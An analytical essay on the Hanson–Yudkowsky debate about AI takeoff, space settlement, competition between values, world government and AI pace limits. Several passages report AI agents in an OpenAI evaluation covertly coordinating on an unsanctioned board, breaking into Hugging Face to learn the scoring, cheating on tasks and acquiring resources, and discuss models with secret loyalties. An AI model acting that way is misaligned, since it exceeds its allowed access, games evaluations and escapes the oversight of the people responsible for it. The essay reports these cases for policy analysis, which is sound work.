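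A race for unclaimed stars ends when every reachable star has an owner, but owners must keep putting resources into defence for as long as any neighbour might attack. The fear of attack could do even more damage than the weapons, because an owner who expects to lose a star has every reason to use it up now instead of waiting, as a secure owner could. Sandberg cites earlier work arguing that the same energy will support far more computation once the universe is colder, so using resources too early can lose a factor of 10³⁰.

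Sandberg found no support for the view that settlement itself wastes a significant amount, but he warned that "there can be major waste" if distant groups lose contact without good ground rules in place. Hanson's 2008 chapter implies a similar deadline. While the region near Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced forces can overtake settlers who break away. This gets harder as growth there slows, and settlers with enough of a head start will be out of reach.

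This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than the phrase he borrowed from Hanson does. The loss from speed looks modest, but insecure ownership could ruin a great deal. People could prevent that if, before the first ships leave, they set rules that hold everywhere.

### Which values would win?

Secure ownership doesn't determine what the owners will want. Carlsmith separates waste that nobody wants from the deeper problem that good values may themselves be a handicap. In an arms race, or a race to burn the commons, every party would prefer that all of them slowed down, so they have a common interest in a treaty. A treaty may not help if good values are a handicap.

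The "strategy-stealing assumption", a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that good values are no handicap in competition. Someone who wants happy people can copy every move of someone who wants paperclips, and differ only in how they use the resources they gain. Shulman's patient settlers do this. Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and it has no interest in an agreement to stop. Good agents may also face milder handicaps if they refuse to lie or to run an economy on suffering, or if they devote more resources than their rivals to keeping their values stable.

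On Sandberg's figures, a locust gains little by burning a galaxy, so the handicap may be larger within a crowded economy than at the frontier. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described two ways this could happen. In the first, uploads hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make decisions about their lives. Uploads that keep whole minds lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. In the second, the workers are conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete.

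Bostrom argued that today's comfort is a poor guide to the future, since it depends on people having fewer children than they could support. Uploads could copy themselves, perhaps doubling their numbers in days, and their population would then grow faster than any economy could, until average income fell close to subsistence. Even if the minds he valued kept everything they already owned, he thought it would be a disaster if their share of the universe dwindled, because they could have done so much with the rest.

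He considered trying to stop such competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes might prevent copying mistakes, but new aims can also emerge when minds learn, enhance themselves or combine modules, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply. The alternative is to change incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising whole minds. A state that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, though a minimal one might be enough. He did not claim that evolution was heading for either outcome, and he saw no strong reason to think that it was or wasn't.

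Bostrom's argument is most convincing when competition never ends. Shulman's settlers can postpone what they value because their competition will end when they run out of galaxies to settle, but a firm or state that waits until it has no competitors may never get to pursue what it values.

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk by the researcher Beren Millidge, makes the opposite case. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which keeps many species alive. Millidge argues that human kindness and fairness came out of hard competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and cooperation needs ways to punish cheats. Societies of AIs might arrive at similar values for the same reasons.

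Millidge's conditions for this include roughly equal power, gains from trade, repeated dealings between agents who remember each other, and minds too limited to calculate in every case whether cheating would benefit them. Most of these don't hold at Hanson's leading edge, because the settlers there share a strategy but hardly interact. Hanson thought selection further back might favour groups that cooperate closely along a common path and shut out everyone else. Millidge's conditions are more likely to hold in a dense economy, though Millidge grants that very capable AIs might work out the best moment to defect and need no moral rules.

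A commenter pressed this point under *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the version of the talk on the forum LessWrong, arguing that an AI that understands strategy well enough can cooperate or explore whenever that is useful, without caring about friendship or being curious. Bostrom had similarly argued that people wear expensive watches to show that they are rich, but a lender would rather see a bank statement. If better technology can replace such displays of wealth, it may also be able to replace friendship.

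Carlsmith is less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they would be conscious if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. He still thinks such a world could be very bad, and that the best futures need considerable constraints on competition. But he finds the remedies frightening, since they might include bans on creating certain kinds of minds and limits on growth and reproduction. He compares them to Cronus, who in myth ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Asked where this left him, Carlsmith gave an answer he acknowledged was a bit boring, that the world needs the right mix of control from above and freedom from below.

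Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this on 9 December 2008, under a post called "Two Visions Of Heritage". Hanson wrote there that people inherit their abilities, beliefs and values from a long history of competition, and that their values should keep changing as this inheritance grows. He expected some people from our time to survive as "ancients" at the margins of a far richer world. He doubted that anyone would enforce a legal system that gave these few ancients most of the income, but he thought future people would probably enforce limited property rights, for example in land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. He thought even a tiny share of such wealth would be plenty to live on.

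Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether there was any change in values that he would regard as a disaster. If hardly anyone in the future shares your values, Yudkowsky argued, you should expect that future to contain very little of what you care about. He asked Hanson to name a good thing he expected to exist even if almost nobody valued it for its own sake. If there was none, Yudkowsky argued, people should take almost any risk to prevent such a future. He also asked Hanson to explain, step by step, how a poor majority of AIs would reject a legal system that favoured the ancients and replace it.

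Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wished it to be. He could accept some changes, such as ems being only mildly upset at dying when many recent copies of them are still alive. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him.

Yudkowsky wanted his AI to follow what people would value after full reflection. He accepted that values could change, but objected to letting competition determine how. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses the same worry, that competition between digital minds or a rush into space could produce a world that virtually nobody would have chosen. Hanson's example of an em who minds death less doesn't remove this worry. Such an em's life can still go well, whereas Bostrom's modules have no lives that could go well or badly, and Hanson gave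 no reason to think that values would stop changing before minds became like those modules.

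## Are people safer under one power or under many?

Chris, a commenter on "Singletons Rule OK", argued against any single power. "Any government with absolute power terrifies me absolutely", Chris wrote, whoever controlled it. A lone ruler could turn tyrant, a ruling group would fight over control, a democracy can rush into disaster, and somebody has to write the first constitution. Chris preferred rival powers, even with many casualties, because there would at least be periods in which nobody ruled everything. Chris thought that a tyrant would eventually take over a singleton and that, if the tyrant controlled physical space and every advanced machine, there would be little hope of freedom returning.

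### Does power corrupt machines?

Yudkowsky replied that "Acton is for humans", referring to the historian Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. He said that keeping this human weakness out of an AI would be "as easy as not growing pizza on a palm tree". He granted that it was hard to create a Friendly AI and to trust the people who would set it up.

This is a good answer for a mind that programmers design by hand. People may be corruptible because ancestors who used power for themselves left more descendants, and a designed mind has no such ancestors. But developers now train a model on a vast amount of human writing and then reward the behaviour they want, and either step can produce habits that nobody chose. An AI with the wrong aims would also misuse power from the start, without having to be corrupted first.

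An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how reliably a leading developer can set those aims. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that cheated on tasks, acquired resources and chose leaders. One incident doesn't give a failure rate, but the agents had aims that OpenAI had not meant to give them. Yudkowsky's reply to Chris therefore depends on solving a problem that developers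 haven't yet solved.

If they do solve it, Chris's question about who sets up the singleton becomes more urgent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone seizing a state has always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. AI that does their work removes this check. A head of state could deploy AIs loyal to him personally. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse such work, test for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several parties.

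Their argument only partly supports Chris's position. Shared access is a way to keep power divided, but a coup of this kind would begin in a world with many powers already. Rivalry could even make such a coup easier if a government that feared falling behind gave its leaders unchecked control of military AI.

### A government without rivals

Hanson's worries about a single government have changed since the debate. Around 2010 he wrote on Overcoming Bias that the world would quite likely try a stronger world government soon. With no outside threats, such a government could preserve itself even if it did harm. He also expected it to promise too much and inspire little loyalty, so the first attempt might end with many people vowing "never again". He advised those who wanted a lasting world government to improve how government works first.

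Other economists and libertarians raised similar objections. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), thought exaggerated fears of doomsday might be used to justify a world government that then turned totalitarian, though he said he had never lost sleep over it. The Cato Institute has argued that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. That objection seems to me especially strong against a singleton that also controls space.

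In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson added slow decay to the list of dangers, alongside entrenched tyranny and a single point of failure. Large software systems get harder to change as their parts become entangled, until their owners throw them away and start again. Legal codes and empires seem to decay similarly, while nature and industries with many firms keep innovating. He asked which kind of system global governance resembles, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. If a galactic operating system like Yudkowsky's did decay, it would be hard to replace because there would be no other system to move to.

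More recently Hanson has worried about a world government that works well. He invented "futarchy", in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. This government might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while its culture drifted and its people dwindled "comfortably toward extinction". In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he suggests that past governments may have allowed competition, which kept cultures healthy, largely because they were too weak to prevent it.

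This is close to Yudkowsky's fear of an unFriendly AI, since in both cases a capable system pursues the wrong goal and nobody is left who can stop it. But Hanson also thinks a large futarchy with a goal that rules out the collapse of civilisation "might be just what we need to get us to the stars". He and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether competition is a good way to correct bad goals.

Bostrom made the main argument for accepting these dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that finds it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, ordinary policing by separate states would fail, and only very thorough surveillance and some form of global governance might prevent disaster. Bostrom discussed the dangers of both, and thought the strength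 of the case for them depended on how probable the hypothesis was. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early draft, Hanson doubted that technology was moving in this direction and warned against relying too heavily on governance for extreme cases. Bostrom's argument is a much stronger reason to want a worldwide ban on particular technologies than to put everything else under the same authority.

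### Would AIs respect human property?

Yudkowsky feared that AIs would coordinate to cut people out of their legal systems, while Hanson expected limited property rights to survive because they keep the peace. Hanson thought a property right lasts when those with the power to enforce it also benefit from it. A few firms could in theory own every word and charge for its use, he noted, but nobody would enforce such a system. He argued that if AIs took what people owned, each AI would have to wonder whose property would be taken next.

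That protection depends on whether AIs can rob people without making their own property less secure. European settlers in North America and Australia took land from indigenous peoples on a huge scale and still kept dependable property rights among themselves. They could easily tell who belonged to which group, and the people they robbed were usually too weak to stop them. AIs could likewise find it easy to tell humans from AIs, and humans could be too weak to stop them.

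Hanson's argument is stronger if people and AIs are hard to separate, for instance if both own shares in the same companies, or if many minds are ems with human relatives. When Yudkowsky asked how AIs would come to reject the old owners' laws, Hanson said only that he might write a post about rebellion against legacies.

The Hugging Face incident gives some support to Yudkowsky's premise, because hundreds of agents coordinated when they should have been working separately. But they came from one developer and faced the same evaluation. AIs with different makers and conflicting interests might find it much harder to agree.

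People could also lose their influence without any agreement among AIs. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do the work for less, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. These losses reinforce each other, because people with less income also have less political influence to defend what remains. Mohseni's bargaining model describes the same loss of leverage, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* it spreads through a whole society and no AI has to plan it.

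One reply is that people would still own the companies and have the vote, and could ask loyal AI advisers to look after their interests. These safeguards seem enough for people to notice the problem, but competition could still stop them from fixing it. An honest adviser might tell shareholders that their firm will fail unless it lets machines make the decisions, and tell a government that its army will lose unless it does the same. Shareholders and governments could all follow good advice and still help bring about a world that none of them wanted. To avoid that, they would need a rule that also bound their competitors.

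Hanson could reply that people who lose influence would still have plenty to live on if they kept even a tiny share of future wealth. But someone would have to keep enforcing their right to that share after they stopped being useful, so the reply depends on his argument about property.

### How far ahead is the leader?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson had to guess whether one project would pull far ahead and whether AI would speed up its own development. Evidence now exists on both questions, but it is much better on the second.

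Outsiders cannot measure the lead precisely because companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), judged that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was winning the race. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". That looks more like the close competition Hanson expected than like one project far ahead of all others.

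In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" work when it did most of it from broad instructions while a person supervised, and none of the work was fully autonomous. To make the estimate, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 lowest-level categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

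The share of work that Claude leads is rising very fast, but it doesn't directly measure the pace of progress. Suppose Claude finished the 26% of the work that it led instantly, and everything else took as long as before. The whole would take 74% of the old time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. In general, if AI does a share s of the work instantly and doesn't affect the rest, the speed-up is 1/(1 − s). A share of 50% doubles the pace, 90% multiplies it by ten and 99% by a hundred. So the speed-up from automation could be modest for years and then become explosive as the last human steps disappear, much as Yudkowsky expected. Or it could stall at steps that AI can't hurry, such as experiments waiting for computing power. The formula leaves out Claude's help with work it doesn't lead, and Claude itself produced the ratings.

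METR staff spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They tentatively guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

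The feedback that Yudkowsky described is therefore real, but so far it has only doubled the earlier pace, and a foom would need at least a hundredfold gain in ability, if not a millionfold one. Some expect the feedback to grow quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its own successors without human help) less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates might be wrong. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028.

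None of this yet shows that a foom would be local. If every leading company doubles its pace, a rival three months behind stays three months behind, but those three months contain as much progress as six used to, so the leader can do more with the same lead. Secrecy could widen the gap further, as on Yudkowsky's steep slope. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

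Hanson's point about reaction times also looks less reassuring than it did, because rivals and governments can't respond to an event they haven't heard about. Yudkowsky and his co-authors say that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that the company did not give even a partial public account until the end of July. Hanson was still sceptical in his March 2023 post "AI Risk, Again". He thought a takeover by one AI needed an unlikely series of steps, in which it improved far faster than earlier technologies, turned from a tool into an agent with very different goals, and did so without its owners noticing.

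### A halt or a speed limit?

Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic about building AI safely, and he no longer proposes to build it first. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and calls for "a sufficiently aggressive policy response". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban, with monitoring of the advanced chips that developers need and a willingness to use force as a last resort.

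Yudkowsky hinted at this to Hanson in 2008, when he said that regulation to slow AI would be a better fallback than fighting to win. Like his ban on tormenting captive minds, the new proposal requires somebody to be able to control what people run on their own machines. States could enforce a ban on superintelligence by treaty and remain independent in everything else. But the inspectors would need real power over every government with a large stock of chips, and Chris would have asked who would oversee them.

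Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to keep building AI, but more slowly. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how fast developers may use AI to build better AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help make the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow parts of the plan, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it has delayed training.

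A compulsory wait before a model produces a successor roughly fits Hanson's concern about reaction times. It gives evaluators and rivals time to see what the model can do, and it weakens the feedback that could turn a small lead into supremacy. The wait doesn't require a single ruler, because the companies stay independent and compete under the same limits.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had welcomed Amodei's first essay in September. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that by December his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Karpf had agreed in September that an unrestrained race was a recipe for the worst outcomes, but he objected to letting the industry police itself, and especially to trusting the man whose company was in front.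 The objection is fair, since limiting the pace of development could protect the leading company from challengers. It supports having a public authority that the companies don't control do the policing, and Amodei's plan does give government the power to block risky training.

The greater difficulty is outside American law. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. China would have to accept limits on its own progress from a country that openly intends to stay ahead of it. If China refused, an American developer could lose its whole lead during a 90-day wait, and the pressure to drop the limit would be greatest when the race was closest.
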